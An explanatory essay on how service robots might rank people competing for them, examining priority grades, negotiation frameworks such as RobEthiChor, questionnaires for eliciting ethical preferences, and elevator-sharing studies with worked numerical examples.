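# Ethical priority grades for robots: gathering them from people and testing them before use

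## What a priority grade is and how a robot uses one

A priority grade is a number that represents how much precedence a condition or characteristic should give a person when a robot cannot serve everyone at once. Typical examples are old age, disability, urgency and travelling with a small child. The idea belongs to machine ethics, a field in which researchers look for moral constraints that engineers can build into automated systems. It applies to service robots, which guide visitors, carry medicines or fetch supplies in airports, shopping malls and hospitals. Transplant programmes already use similar numbers to rank patients, but the idea is much newer for robots.

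Suppose a mall's only guide robot is taking Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, an elderly man, stops it and asks to be taken to the pharmacy. Both need the robot now, so either Bob has to wait or Alice and the child do. This example comes from *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* by Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), who also have airports and hospitals in mind. The robot needs a rule for deciding who waits, even if the rule is only first come, first served.

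### How service robots order requests today

Roboticists have mostly treated such interruptions as a scheduling problem, as Reichert and colleagues note, and have solved it with fixed priorities or central control. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) uses fixed priorities in a simulated hospital where robots and human porters share the deliveries. The porters' jobs, which include loading and unloading the robots, wait in one queue, and the software sorts that queue by priority, then by deadline, then by order of arrival. Priority depends only on what is being delivered. Laboratory specimens get level 1, the most urgent, and have 25 minutes to arrive; medication and instruments get level 2; supplies get level 4 and may take two hours. In a fleet of two or more robots, only an urgent request may take the last idle one.

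The demand in this simulation came from 33,079 real transport requests at the University Medical Center Freiburg. The records contain no priorities or deadlines, so Siwek and Świetlicka assumed both. They treated every specimen as urgent, which made 84 percent of the simulated jobs urgent. A top priority gives a job little precedence when most other jobs share it. With porters doing all the carrying, 3.79 percent of urgent jobs arrived late or not at all. When Siwek and Świetlicka stopped treating every specimen as urgent, that figure was 0.24 percent, while lateness over all jobs hardly changed.

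Open-RMF, open-source software for coordinating robot fleets from different makers, has a coarser scheme. Its priority class, documented in ROS's *Class BinaryPriorityScheme*, lets developers mark a request only as high or low priority. The software chooses a robot by auction. According to OSRF's *Tasks in RMF*, each fleet that can do a job submits a cost, and a dispatcher awards the job to, for example, the fleet with the earliest finish time or the lowest cost. The auction does not determine which person waits. Operators do run into these limits. In *Dispatch Queue vs Direct Queue*, a post on a forum for robot developers, ItamarEliakim-R described a customer who needs to change the priority of tasks already assigned to a fleet when urgent packages arrive.

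In some hospitals that have bought robots, staff decide the order of the robot's tasks and don't give it the most urgent work. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes TUG, a robot attached to a medication cart. A pharmacy worker calls it, types in the sequence of deliveries and loads it, but medicines for immediate administration do not go by robot. Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, announced a plan for three TUGs, in which two would follow a regular schedule and the third would take ad hoc requests. Patients can sometimes call a robot directly, but only for minor requests. *Study protocol for the implementation and evaluation of a digital-robotic-based intervention* describes a trial, due to start in April 2022, in which an app sends requests for drinks or cool packs directly to a ward robot and the existing emergency bell remains in place.

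None of these methods handles Alice and Bob well. They want the same kind of task, so a priority fixed by task type cannot rank one above the other, and no member of staff is available to decide. The robot could serve them in order of arrival, but that order would stay the same even if Bob were having a heart attack. An ethical grade adds information about the people. It reflects how much somebody other than the scheduling engineer thinks a small child, old age or an urgent need should count.

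### From a question to an action

Getting from that judgement to a moving robot takes seven steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Choose the considerations. Somebody draws up the list of conditions that can earn precedence, and designers can write their own moral beliefs into the list without noticing, as Reichert and colleagues concede.
2. Ask people. Researchers put questions to users, professionals or the public, a procedure known as elicitation, and a different wording or a different crowd may bring different answers.
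3. Turn the answers into numbers. "Quite important" becomes a 4, and the 4 may look more exact than the thought behind it.
4. Combine people. Aggregation, the merging of many answers into one, can produce a number that nobody holds: half the group answers 1, half answers 5, and the average is 3.
5. Detect who has which condition. A user ticks a box in an app, a nurse enters it or a sensor infers it, and any of them can be wrong.
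6. Compute a score. The software adds or multiplies the grades that apply to each person, and may count one need twice when an elderly man also reports a health condition that comes with his age.
7. Act. The robot carries on or turns round, and the higher score may still pull it away from a task that it cannot safely drop.

Some systems use priorities that their designers set without asking anyone. One example is the scheduler in Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi's *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026), which plans nurses' shifts and robots' tasks together. Its formula multiplies every shortage of staff or robot service by weights (numbers that set how much each consideration counts against the others) for the ward, the time of day and the missing skill or service. This is a concern because changing weights can change the plan. When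 they varied the weights in a companion formula for workload and running costs, using one made-up hospital, a setting that favoured fairness produced a plan with five night shifts, where the baseline had three. For real use, they advise planners to ask staffing and robotics stakeholders for their relative priorities, then test again how the plan changes when the weights vary around the chosen values.

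The fourth step also involves a choice about whose grades the robot uses. It can use each user's own, as in Reichert and colleagues' proposal, where every user brings a personal table and the robot compares the two that apply. Or a hospital, an airport or a regulator can set one table for everyone. Personal grades let people decide their own values and avoid the need to average the grades of a whole public. But people can tailor them to their own advantage. A father who always travels with a toddler, for example, can give small children a 5 and everything else a 1. A common table removes that temptation, at least once it is fixed, but people who disagree with it must still live under it, and somebody must justify how it was made.

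### Why people may overstate their own priority

The fifth step, detection, is hard even when every sensor works, because people have a reason to misreport. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) illustrate this with a toy example in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. A care robot looks after three patients in separate rooms. Hallways of different lengths connect the rooms to each other and to a charging station, and travel drains the robot's battery. Each patient may send a request at any time, for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. Every request has a priority, but the system deliberately withholds it from the robot because patients might otherwise always claim the highest.

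Suppose the robot did receive each patient's stated priority and served the highest first. A patient who admits she only wants water would wait behind anyone who claims more. Claiming an emergency would never delay her water and would often get it to her sooner. The patients in the other two rooms have the same incentive, so before long all three would claim emergencies. The robot would then have three identical labels, much as it would in a hospital where 84 percent of jobs are urgent, and couldn't use them to put a patient with a real emergency first.

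Baum and colleagues replace the stated priority with probabilities for the tasks that may lie behind a request. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but the robot also loses information about which request is urgent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a hundred is for reanimation, worth 1,000 points, and the rest are for water, worth 1 point. Then any request is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11 points. If all three rooms have the same odds, all three score 11, and the robot cannot tell which patient is dying. A working system would need other evidence, such as a separate emergency bell or a check on the claim. Reichert and colleagues suggest scanning a boarding pass before the robot accepts that a traveller is about to miss a flight, but no such document exists for pain or exhaustion.

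The same toy robot runs into trouble at the last step too. It is in the first room, where a patient needs reanimation. It has enough charge to help, but not to get back to the charging station afterwards. More reanimations are likely later in the day. A robot that maximises expected utility adds up, for each option, the value of every possible outcome times its probability:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

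Saving one life now counts as 1 and an even chance of saving each of three later patients counts as 1.5, so the robot turns round and leaves to recharge. Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would call this wrong, and that even those who would not should hesitate to build such a machine, because nobody who saw it leave would trust it again. They conclude that a robot needs explicit rules that forbid some actions whatever the score. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their effects, can answer that the loss of trust is also an effect and belongs in the sum. Baum and colleagues more or less accept this for a machine that is a full moral agent and would take such effects into account, but they do not think autonomous systems are such agents.

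### What the numbers have to mean

Calculating scores of this sort means assuming a good deal about the grades that go into them. Numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order, like places in a race, where the winner may finish a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, the gaps between numbers also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as minutes of waiting, has a true zero, so 20 minutes is twice as long as 10.

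If a robot only sorts jobs by priority, only the order of the grades matters. In Siwek and Świetlicka's queue, changing the supplies' priority from 4 to 400 would not move any job. When a robot adds grades together, the size of each grade also matters. In Reichert and colleagues' example, Alice gives health conditions a 5, people with a small child a 4 and elderly people a 2. Suppose a grandmother with a toddler and a man with a heart condition both want the robot. The table shows who comes first under Alice's grades and under two other sets of numbers that keep her ranking.

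| Numbering | Grandmother (child + elderly) | Man (health condition) | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's grades, from 1 to 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 | The grandmother |
| Same order, different gaps | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 | The man |
| Same gaps, scale from 0 to 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | Neither: a tie |

In the middle row, Alice's order is unchanged but the winner is different, so a ranking alone is not enough to justify adding grades. An interval scale is not enough either. In the bottom row, every gap between grades is the same as before, but the result changes again because shifting the scale down by one takes two points from the grandmother, who has two conditions, and only one from the man. To compare people with different numbers of conditions, the grades need a true zero that stands for no extra precedence, and a 4 has to mean twice as much precedence as a 2. Even then, adding grades is right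 only if a second condition counts in full on top of the first.

There is no evidence that a person who picks a number from 1 to 5 in an app has thought about any of this. Reichert and colleagues formally define a user's profile as an order over conditions, but have the robot add up the numbers. This does no harm in the case of Alice and Bob, because both grade a small child above old age, so Alice goes first under any positive numbers that preserve their rankings. The risk is in cases like the grandmother's, where several lower grades together outweigh a higher one.

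### Checking a grade

A test of priority grades can measure agreement or stability. Agreement is how closely different people's answers match. Alice gives small children a 4 and Bob gives them a 5, which is close, but they differ more on elderly people, whom Alice gives a 2 and Bob a 4. Stability is how closely one person's answers match when asked the same question again. If Alice gives a group a 4 today and a 2 next month, a robot using her grade would be acting on a mood. Two people can each give stable answers and still disagree, so a researcher who asks everyone only once cannot tell whether people hold lasting differences or their answers change from one time to the next.

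Verification checks whether the software applies the grades as specified. Reichert and colleagues invented ten users, paired each with every other, and had each member of a pair interrupt the other, which made 90 cases. They worked out the right answer to each case by hand, and the program matched all 90. They write of validating correctness, but a test with fictional users can show only that the program follows the grades, not whether the grades are any good.

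Validating the grades means checking whether they measure what they are meant to measure and are fit to guide the decision. Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi describe their study as numerical verification, not clinical validation, since it used no real roster, staffing policy or robot data. For Alice's grades, validation would mean finding out whether she still stands by her 2 for elderly people after watching the robot leave an old man waiting because of it. Reichert and colleagues name user studies as a next step and expect that these could reveal mismatches between the preferences people state and what they experience.

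## Robots that let users' grades decide who goes first

Mashal Afzal Memon and Marco Autili of the University of L'Aquila worked on two projects that turned users' grades into working robot software. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two robots, each serving one person, negotiate when both need the same thing, such as an elevator. The self-negotiation framework of Reichert and colleagues, the source of the mall example of Alice and Bob, applies the same idea to one robot that several people want at once. In both, the software works out whether one user's personal grades favour the other person.

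### What the robot knows about each user

Users set up an ethical profile in an app. The profile is a list of dispositions, which are rules such as "give precedence to elderly people", and the user grades each one from 1 to 5. The grades can change with the setting. In one of Memon and colleagues' examples, Alice gives injured people a 3 at an airport and a 4 in a hospital.

The app also stores the user's status, a list of conditions that are true or false of that person at the moment, such as being elderly, injured or about to miss a flight. Users tick these themselves and may leave any out, though the robot can work out some from its sensors or a scanned boarding card. Because each condition is only true or false, a sprained ankle and a broken leg both count as "injured" and earn the same points.

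A condition that is true of somebody activates the matching disposition, and the robot adds up the grades of all the active dispositions. Both groups call the total an ethical impact:

impact = Σ grade(d), over every disposition d that the person's conditions activate

The robot can therefore use Bob's grades to score Alice's needs as well as his own. Reichert and colleagues argue that this stops a profile from favoring its owner, since a high grade for emergencies applies to everybody's emergencies. But the father who always travels with a toddler can still favor himself by grading that situation highly, even though the calculation treats everyone alike.

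Both systems use the grades only for what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls soft ethics, which covers personal preferences about what the law leaves open. He separates this from hard ethics, which here means laws and regulations. An emergency that falls under hard ethics overrides the negotiation at any point.

### Two robots and one elevator

In Memon and colleagues' airport scenario, Alice is an athlete with an injured leg and Bob is an elderly man who is late for his flight. Each travels in a wheelchair with a robot, and the elevator has room for only one wheelchair and its robot. The robots take turns making offers. In each offer, a robot names the task, taking the elevator, and discloses some of its user's conditions, but never the user's grades.

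The robot that receives an offer scores it with its own user's grades. It then subtracts the score of its own user's full status, worked out with the same grades:

U = impact(sender's disclosed conditions) − impact(receiver's own conditions)

If U is above zero, the receiver accepts and the sender goes first. Bob's robot begins by disclosing that he is elderly. Alice gives elderly people a 2, and her own needs come to 4, so U is −2 and her robot refuses. Her robot then discloses her injury, but Bob's robot refuses to let her go first. Bob's robot adds that he is about to miss his flight. Alice gives emergencies a 5, which raises Bob's total to 7 and U to 3, so her robot accepts. Bob takes the elevator, and Alice waits or finds another.

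Each new offer adds one condition, starting with the one the sender's user grades highest. This limits what strangers' robots learn about each other's users. A robot with nothing left to disclose sends an empty offer, which keeps the negotiation open until the other robot has disclosed everything too. If neither has accepted by then, they end the negotiation and use a default rule such as first come, first served.

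An agreement under these rules is attractive because the person who waits has put the other person first by his or her own grades, so no majority or official has overruled anyone. But the rules disadvantage generous people. Somebody who grades only his own conditions highly will rarely concede, and will go first whenever he meets somebody whose grades favour him. When two such people meet, the default rule decides.

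### One robot and two users

Reichert and colleagues have one robot conduct both sides of the negotiation, playing Alice and Bob in turn. In their mall example, Alice is using the robot when Bob interrupts. Their profiles follow, with the conditions that are true of each person.

| Give precedence to | Alice's grade | Bob's grade | True of |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 | Alice |
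| Elderly people | 2 | 4 | Bob |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 | Neither |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 | Alice |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 | Neither |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 | Neither |

Alice's needs total 4 + 3 = 7 under her own grades, and Bob's total 2. Under Bob's grades, Alice's needs total 5 + 3 = 8 and his own total 4. Both sets of grades put Alice first, so there is no real conflict of values to settle.

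The robot still negotiates in rounds. As in the elevator case, the receiver accepts an offer if U is above zero. Otherwise, if the number of conditions disclosed so far is smaller than the number of offers the receiver could make, the receiver rejects the offer and makes a counter-offer. If not, the receiver quits. A user with two conditions can make two offers, and a user with one condition can make one.

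1. Bob is interrupting, so the robot makes the first offer on his behalf and discloses that he is elderly. By Alice's grades U is 2 − 7 = −5. Alice has two possible offers, so her side rejects and replies.
2. The robot discloses that Alice has a small child. By Bob's grades U is 5 − 4 = 1. Bob's side accepts, and the robot carries on to the bathroom with Alice.

Now suppose the robot discloses Alice's urgency before it discloses the child. The published rules allow this, because they require one more condition per round but do not fix the order. Bob's grades give urgency a 3, so U is 3 − 4 = −1. Bob has only one possible offer, so his side quits before the calculation includes the child, which would have decided the outcome.

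Alice keeps the robot anyway because she had it first. But if Bob had the robot and Alice interrupted, she would have to wait under the same order of disclosure, even though both profiles favour her by a wide margin.

| Who has the robot | Child disclosed first | Urgency disclosed first |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, and Bob interrupts | Agreement: Alice goes first | No agreement: Alice keeps the robot by default |
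| Bob, and Alice interrupts | Agreement: Alice goes first | No agreement: Bob keeps the robot by default |

The older system does not have this problem. Under its rules, Bob's side would have stayed in the negotiation, and Alice's second offer, urgency plus child, would have scored 8 against 4. Disclosing the sender's highest-graded condition first would also have worked here, since Alice grades the child above urgency. But that fix is less reliable, because the decision depends on the receiver's grades, which may rank the conditions differently.

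Gradual disclosure also has less purpose when there is only one robot. Two robots have a reason to withhold information from each other, but a single robot already has both users' complete data, which Reichert and colleagues acknowledge as a privacy concern. It could compare the full totals at once without telling either user anything, and that would put Alice first in all four cells of the table. Reichert and colleagues prefer a structured negotiation because they think it supports step-by-step reasoning and decisions that the robot can explain. But a decision doesn't seem easier to explain when it can depend on which of two true facts came up first.

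Full totals would not settle every case, though. Suppose Alice were elderly and Bob had a health condition. Alice's grades would put Bob first, 5 to 2, and Bob's would put Alice first, 4 to 3. Under the published rules, the interrupting user makes the first offer and the other side accepts it, so whoever arrives second gets the robot. In Reichert and colleagues' tests, swapping who interrupted never changed the outcome for a pair, which suggests that they invented no pair in which each user's grades favored the other.

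With three or more people, the robot would have to run several two-person negotiations and combine the results, but nobody has yet written a rule for combining them. Three travellers could each defer to the next in a circle, so that no one would come out first. Reichert and colleagues themselves raise another case, in which several newcomers agree on who should have the robot but its current user disagrees.

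### What adding the grades does

As in the example of the grandmother with the toddler, lower grades can add up to outweigh a higher one. By Alice's grades, a woman who is in a hurry and dislikes crowds (3 + 3) also goes ahead of a man with a health condition (5). Her six grades don't show whether she agrees with that or meant health to come before everything else on the list.

A robot could instead compare only the highest grade that applies to each person. The man with the health condition would then go first, 5 to 3. The result of the original mall case would not change, since Alice leads 4 to 2 by her own grades and 5 to 4 by Bob's. But somebody with five serious needs would get no more precedence than somebody with one. Choosing between the two rules is a moral decision that users do not get to make when they fill in the profile.

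The effect is easier to see with the more detailed characters that Memon and colleagues invented for their tests. Alice is now pregnant as well as injured, and Bob is a 67-year-old retired teacher with a sore leg. In the hospital, Alice goes first because Bob's side concedes. The scores below use Bob's own hospital grades. They assume that each condition activates the disposition it most clearly matches, and that prenatal care and age-related health problems both count as medical needs.

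| Bob's grade for | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Injured people | 3 | 3 |
| People with medical needs | 4 | 4 |
| People in emotional distress | 3 | 3 |
| Pregnant people | 3 | – |
| People with anxiety or crowd stress | 1 | – |
| Elderly people | – | 1 |
| Non-native speakers | – | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** |

The result comes from the grades for pregnancy and crowd stress, which total 4 points, against 3 for old age and a language barrier. Memon and colleagues instead explain it by Bob's willingness to give precedence to people who are injured or have medical needs, but Bob is injured and has medical needs too, so those grades cancel out.

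Without the crowd stress, the result reverses. Alice would score 13 by Bob's grades, a tie, and a tie is not enough for Bob's side to concede. By her own hospital grades her needs would fall from 17 to 14, while Bob's come to 16, so her side would concede instead. The order of two hospital patients therefore depends on whether one of them ticked a box about crowds, a condition to which Bob gives only 1 point. (The same reading of the profiles also reproduces the published result at the airport, where neither side concedes: Alice leads 13 to 10 by her grades and Bob leads 14 to 9 by his.)

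Who goes first also depends heavily on how finely the designer divides the list. Alice gets 3 points for being pregnant and another 4 for her prenatal care, half of her total. Bob's age also counts twice, once directly and once through the health problems that come with it. A designer could change who goes first by merging or splitting a few entries, without altering anyone's grades.

Both groups link their scoring to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone. The resemblance is loose because a utilitarian would consider how much each person loses by waiting. Neither score measures that, so a ten-minute delay counts the same as a ten-second one. Reichert and colleagues consider letting the current user's progress towards her goal count slightly in her favour, which would partly account for this loss, but they have not built it.

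A more basic doubt is whether moral considerations can be added together at all. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) points out that automated negotiation was developed around money and the allocation of resources, and that its methods assume preferences are well defined and commensurable, meaning measurable on one common scale. Prices meet that condition, but it is disputed whether pregnancy and a missed flight do. Grading both from 1 to 5 assumes that they do.

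### What the tests covered

Memon and colleagues ran their software on two Turtlebot 4 robots, small wheeled research machines. They wrote ten characters, with 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions between them, and gave each character grades for an airport and for a hospital. One researcher worked out by hand what each negotiation should produce, and a second repeated this independently as a check. Each of the 45 possible pairs of characters then negotiated four times in each setting.

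The robots reached agreement in 140 of 180 airport runs (77.8 percent) and 132 of 180 hospital runs (73.3 percent), and every result matched the one worked out by hand. Each pair produced the same result every time it was run in the same setting, so the results are better counted by pair: 35 of 45 agreed in the airport and 33 of 45 in the hospital. The outcome differed between the two settings for 16 pairs. Negotiations took 0.672 seconds on average and never much more than a second.

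The agreement rate, which the abstract rounds to "more than 73%", mostly reflects how generous the researchers made their characters. Real travellers might concede far more often or hardly ever. The rate is not a success rate, because the hand-made answers also predicted no agreement in the remaining runs, so those runs were not errors. Memon and colleagues add that a scale from 1 to 5 leaves little difference between offers, which may have reduced the number of agreements.

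Every outcome also matched in the 90 cases that Reichert and colleagues ran, all of them in simulation. A virtual TIAGo robot stood in front of two rooms, one for each user's request.

Both teams also checked whether larger profiles would slow the robot down. They made little difference in the single-robot system, where decisions took about 1 second with ten dispositions and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds with a hundred, including roughly a second of start-up time. The number of rounds matters more when two robots exchange messages over a network. When Memon and colleagues gave each user 100 conditions, all of them true, a negotiation on the robots themselves averaged 11.5 seconds. No real person would report that many conditions at once, and the characters in the main test never had more than eight.

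Speed is not the obstacle, but both sets of experiments are verification only, because no real person supplied any grades. Memon and colleagues list the lack of profiles from real users as a threat to the validity of their findings, and they plan social experiments to see whether people would accept the system. They chose their way of encoding preferences because it was easy to compute and users could understand it, and they say it is neither a general method nor a contribution in its own right.

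Reichert and colleagues also acknowledge their limits. They do not claim that psychologists, philosophers or social scientists would find the approach acceptable. They assume that the robot can drop any task halfway, that it can serve each person without help, and that users cooperate and do not make false claims about themselves. Any of these assumptions could fail in a busy hospital.

### Where the profiles could come from

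Memon and colleagues leave the task of obtaining the grades to others, mentioning questionnaires, surveys, product reviews and social media activity as possible sources. Reichert and colleagues would let users state their grades when they register, start from default grades and adjust them, or have the robot learn from feedback. *Don't You Agree with My Ethics?* (Memon et al., 2023) describes a forerunner of both systems that was meant to use profiles from Exosoul, a University of L'Aquila project to build a "software exoskeleton" that deals with websites, apps and other automated systems according to its owner's moral preferences.

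*Exosoul* (Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) began with a personality questionnaire. It recruited 330 students at L'Aquila and analysed the answers of 317. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes and measured seven traits, including idealism, honesty, conscientiousness and narcissism. A clustering program then grouped students with similar scores. The researchers labelled the groups "virtuous" (210 students) and "opportunist" (107) when there were two, and "legalist", "sensible", "virtuous" and "opportunist" when there were four.

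The opportunists in the two-group version reported more privacy violations, more copyright infringement and less caution online than the virtuous students. However, these were self-reports, and the groups were not sharply separated. The silhouette value, which approaches 1 when people closely resemble their own group and not the others, was 0.3 for two groups and 0.2 for four. Such labels would be of little use to a robot anyway, because it could not work out from the label "virtuous" whether Bob would give a small child priority over a man with a heart condition.

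In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) reported that the project's personality questionnaire had predicted poorly, and concluded that such labels were neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how people would act in specific circumstances. They replaced it with a questionnaire that describes 13 everyday situations and asks what the user would do. In one, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down, a messy line forms, and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. The user answers yes or no to whether they would stop and help, then rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four reasons weighed in the choice: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, personal experience and respect for the law.

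Of the 122 people who started this version, 88 finished it, in an average of 26 minutes. Alfieri and colleagues found the results encouraging. They wrote one situation, about taking ripe fruit from a private park with an open gate, to bring out respect for the law. Of the 88, 76 said they would not take any, and they rated the law at 4.04 on average. But they rated personal experience almost as high, at 4.01. Personal experience scored highly nearly everywhere, and the researchers concede that it therefore revealed little. They intend to split it into two questions, one about personal satisfaction and one about social image.

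In the five situations for which Alfieri and colleagues publish figures, between 80 and 94 percent of people gave the same answer, which also makes it difficult to build personal profiles. Such answers help describe the group but do little to distinguish Alice from Bob, and a system of personal grades depends on that distinction.

Wording may account for some of this uniformity. The fruit question originally asked whether the user would go in and "steal" some. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, criticise "steal" and "messy line" as biased and instead ask whether the user would "grab one". They also consider the four reasons too coarse and note that the questionnaire has no criterion for when a person's answers are consistent enough to reveal a disposition, so a robot using it cannot distinguish a settled value from a passing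 impulse.

Donati and colleagues propose a formal model that would apply a user's answers to situations the user has never seen. The user says what they would do in a scenario and why. The software then replaces the details with more general categories, so that a person in a wheelchair becomes a physically impaired person and a fence becomes a form of access control. From several answers, it infers how the user tends to act in a certain kind of context, and it applies that tendency to similar cases.

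One of their examples resembles the robot's problem. A digital assistant must decide whether to offer its owner's earlier appointment to a tattooed man in a wheelchair. If the owner has made such a swap before, the software must determine which feature of the man mattered. It was presumably the wheelchair and not the tattoo, but a single answer isn't enough to establish that, and a wrong guess would carry over to every later case.

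The approach also records what people would do, which may differ from what they think is right. Donati and colleagues do this deliberately, to describe people's morals without judging them. Their example is a kind person who becomes frustrated or detached in a stressful workplace. A profile built from her behaviour at work might lead a robot to act impatiently on her behalf, when she would rather it acted as she does on a good day. The difference matters a lot for priority grades, because many people who would not give up their own place in a queue still believe that a frail old man should go ahead of them.

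Memon has also proposed a tool that would generate profile-building questionnaires automatically and turn the answers into profiles. That could save work when a system moves from an airport to a hospital and needs a new list of dispositions. But the tool would not by itself settle which grades to use. A robot cannot work out whether to enter a 3 or a 4 from a yes-or-no answer about helping a clerk, or from a tendency to make way for wheelchair users, and in the hospital example one point was enough to decide the case.

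A more direct approach would be to ask users about the decisions the robot will face. Alice could be shown a man with a health condition and a woman who is in a hurry and anxious in crowds, and say who should go first. If she chose the man, that would show that adding her grades misrepresents her. Alfieri and colleagues print no situation that involves this kind of choice. Even the one set in a post office queue is about whether to help the clerk, not whom the clerk should serve first.

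## An elevator robot programmed from a survey

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that gathers the views of people affected by robots, took this more direct approach in 2012 and 2013. It asked people what a robot should do when it and a person need the same elevator, then used the answers to program a real one. AJung Moon, one of its co-founders, describes the pilot in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). The robot had no personal profiles to compare, so it applied one set of answers to everyone.

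In the scenario, a robot delivering mail reaches an elevator that it can't share with a person, for safety reasons according to the Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* The person is either waiting or already inside, and is carrying nothing, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair. The mail is either urgent or not. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions. For each one, eight people ranked four behaviours by how appropriate they were:

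- Yield, and offer to take the next elevator.
- Do nothing and remain by the elevator.
- Refuse to yield, and ask the person to get out because the mail is urgent.
- Start a dialogue by mentioning the urgent mission and asking whether the person is in a hurry.

When the mail was urgent, dialogue came first and doing nothing came last, whoever the person was. When it was not urgent, yielding came first and refusing to yield came last. Moon concludes that ethical behaviour depends heavily on context and is not simply a set of inflexible rules. But two rules cover all of these results: if the mail is urgent, start a dialogue, and if it isn't, yield. Neither rule gives a wheelchair user precedence over somebody with empty hands.

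Asking also doesn't settle who goes first. Motherboard's *how to teach manners to a robot*, which draws on an interview with Moon, reports that the robot let people pass if they said they were in a hurry. Anyone who wanted the elevator had a reason to say yes, like the patients who claim emergencies to get a glass of water sooner. The respondents had ranked only the robot's first action, not what it should do after hearing the answer.

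### How the rankings became rewards

Moon's team worked out which behaviour the respondents found most appropriate in each version and which they found least appropriate. A learning algorithm then tried different behaviours. It received the largest positive reward for the top choice and the largest negative reward for the bottom one, and it continued until it reliably picked the top choice. A simple algorithm of this kind stores a value for each behaviour in each situation and updates it after every try:

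new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each try moves the value. If α is 0.5 and the top choice earns 1, its value rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The robot eventually chooses the behaviour with the highest value.

Since the rewards came straight from the survey, the algorithm could only find the survey's 12 winners. A programmer could have produced the same behavior by entering those winners in a table. Trial and error would be more useful if the rewards depended on something the survey did not contain, such as how people reacted when the robot spoke to them.

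Turning a ranking into a reward can discard a lot of information. A behaviour earns the same reward whether it wins by eight votes to none in one version or by five to three in another. Robohub mentions only the largest rewards, so the middle ranks may have earned something too. Whether they did could change the robot's choice when it is unsure of the situation.

Suppose a sender forgets to mark whether a letter is urgent, and the robot estimates a 40 percent chance that it is. In the table below, the first and last places match the pilot's results, but the middle places are invented. One column gives 1 point for first place, −1 for last and 0 for any place between. The other gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first through fourth place.

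| Behaviour | Rank if urgent | Rank if not urgent | Expected reward, only top and bottom count | Expected reward, every rank counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a dialogue | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Yield | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Refuse to yield | 2 | 4 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The robot yields if only the top and bottom ranks count, but starts a dialogue if every rank counts. Counting every rank assumes that the gaps between ranks are equal, which they may not be. The winning behaviour may also be only the least bad of the four, each of which somebody dislikes.

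The middle ranks might also have shown whether the wheelchair mattered. A respondent could rank refusing to yield second when the person has empty hands and third when the person uses a wheelchair. If the respondent ranks dialogue first and doing nothing last in both cases, that change has no effect on a robot that learns only from the top and bottom ranks.

The team tested the survey-based decisions on a PR2, a large research robot with two arms. Robohub says the robot was programmed to detect which scenario it was in, but Motherboard reports that it could not recognise the conditions on its own. Moon told Motherboard that the experiment was "a lot dumber than you might imagine" because the team had simplified everything except the decision. The pilot showed that survey answers can guide a physical robot's decisions, but it left out the problem of recognising who is in a wheelchair.

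### What eight respondents can show

Eight people were enough for that demonstration but far too few to establish what the public wants. If 30 percent of the public rejected a behaviour, eight people chosen at random would still all approve of it about 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸). A smaller majority among the eight is even weaker evidence. If the public were split evenly between two behaviours, a random group of eight would favour one of them by at least five to three in 73 percent of cases.

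The initiative wanted users, industry, policymakers and academics to shape robot behaviour together. With eight people, each of those groups would have two members on average, too few to tell a disagreement between groups from one between individuals. A larger sample would fix these problems, but the respondents would still be judging a situation in which they lost nothing.

### When the robot takes the elevator first

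Approving of a behaviour in a questionnaire is different from accepting it when one has to wait. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring acceptance with an online experiment. They showed 335 people videos from the point of view of someone at an elevator and asked them to imagine being short of time and carrying heavy shopping. A humanoid robot delivering food arrived, and the elevator had room for only the person or the robot.

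Before each trial, participants read either that the robot would give priority to humans or that it would not always do so. In a baseline trial, the robot said nothing. In the next trial, it either made an appeal ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"), and added that the food was getting cold. Participants chose who should go first, then saw what the robot did. In some groups, it took the elevator regardless of their choice. Whenever the robot went first, participants had to wait 30 seconds.

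The table shows how many were willing to let the robot go first in each of the six groups.

| What participants had read | How the robot asked | What it then did | Willing without a request | Willing after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives priority to humans | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| It gives priority to humans | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| It does not always give priority | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% |
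| It gives priority to humans | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| It gives priority to humans | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
| It does not always give priority | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |

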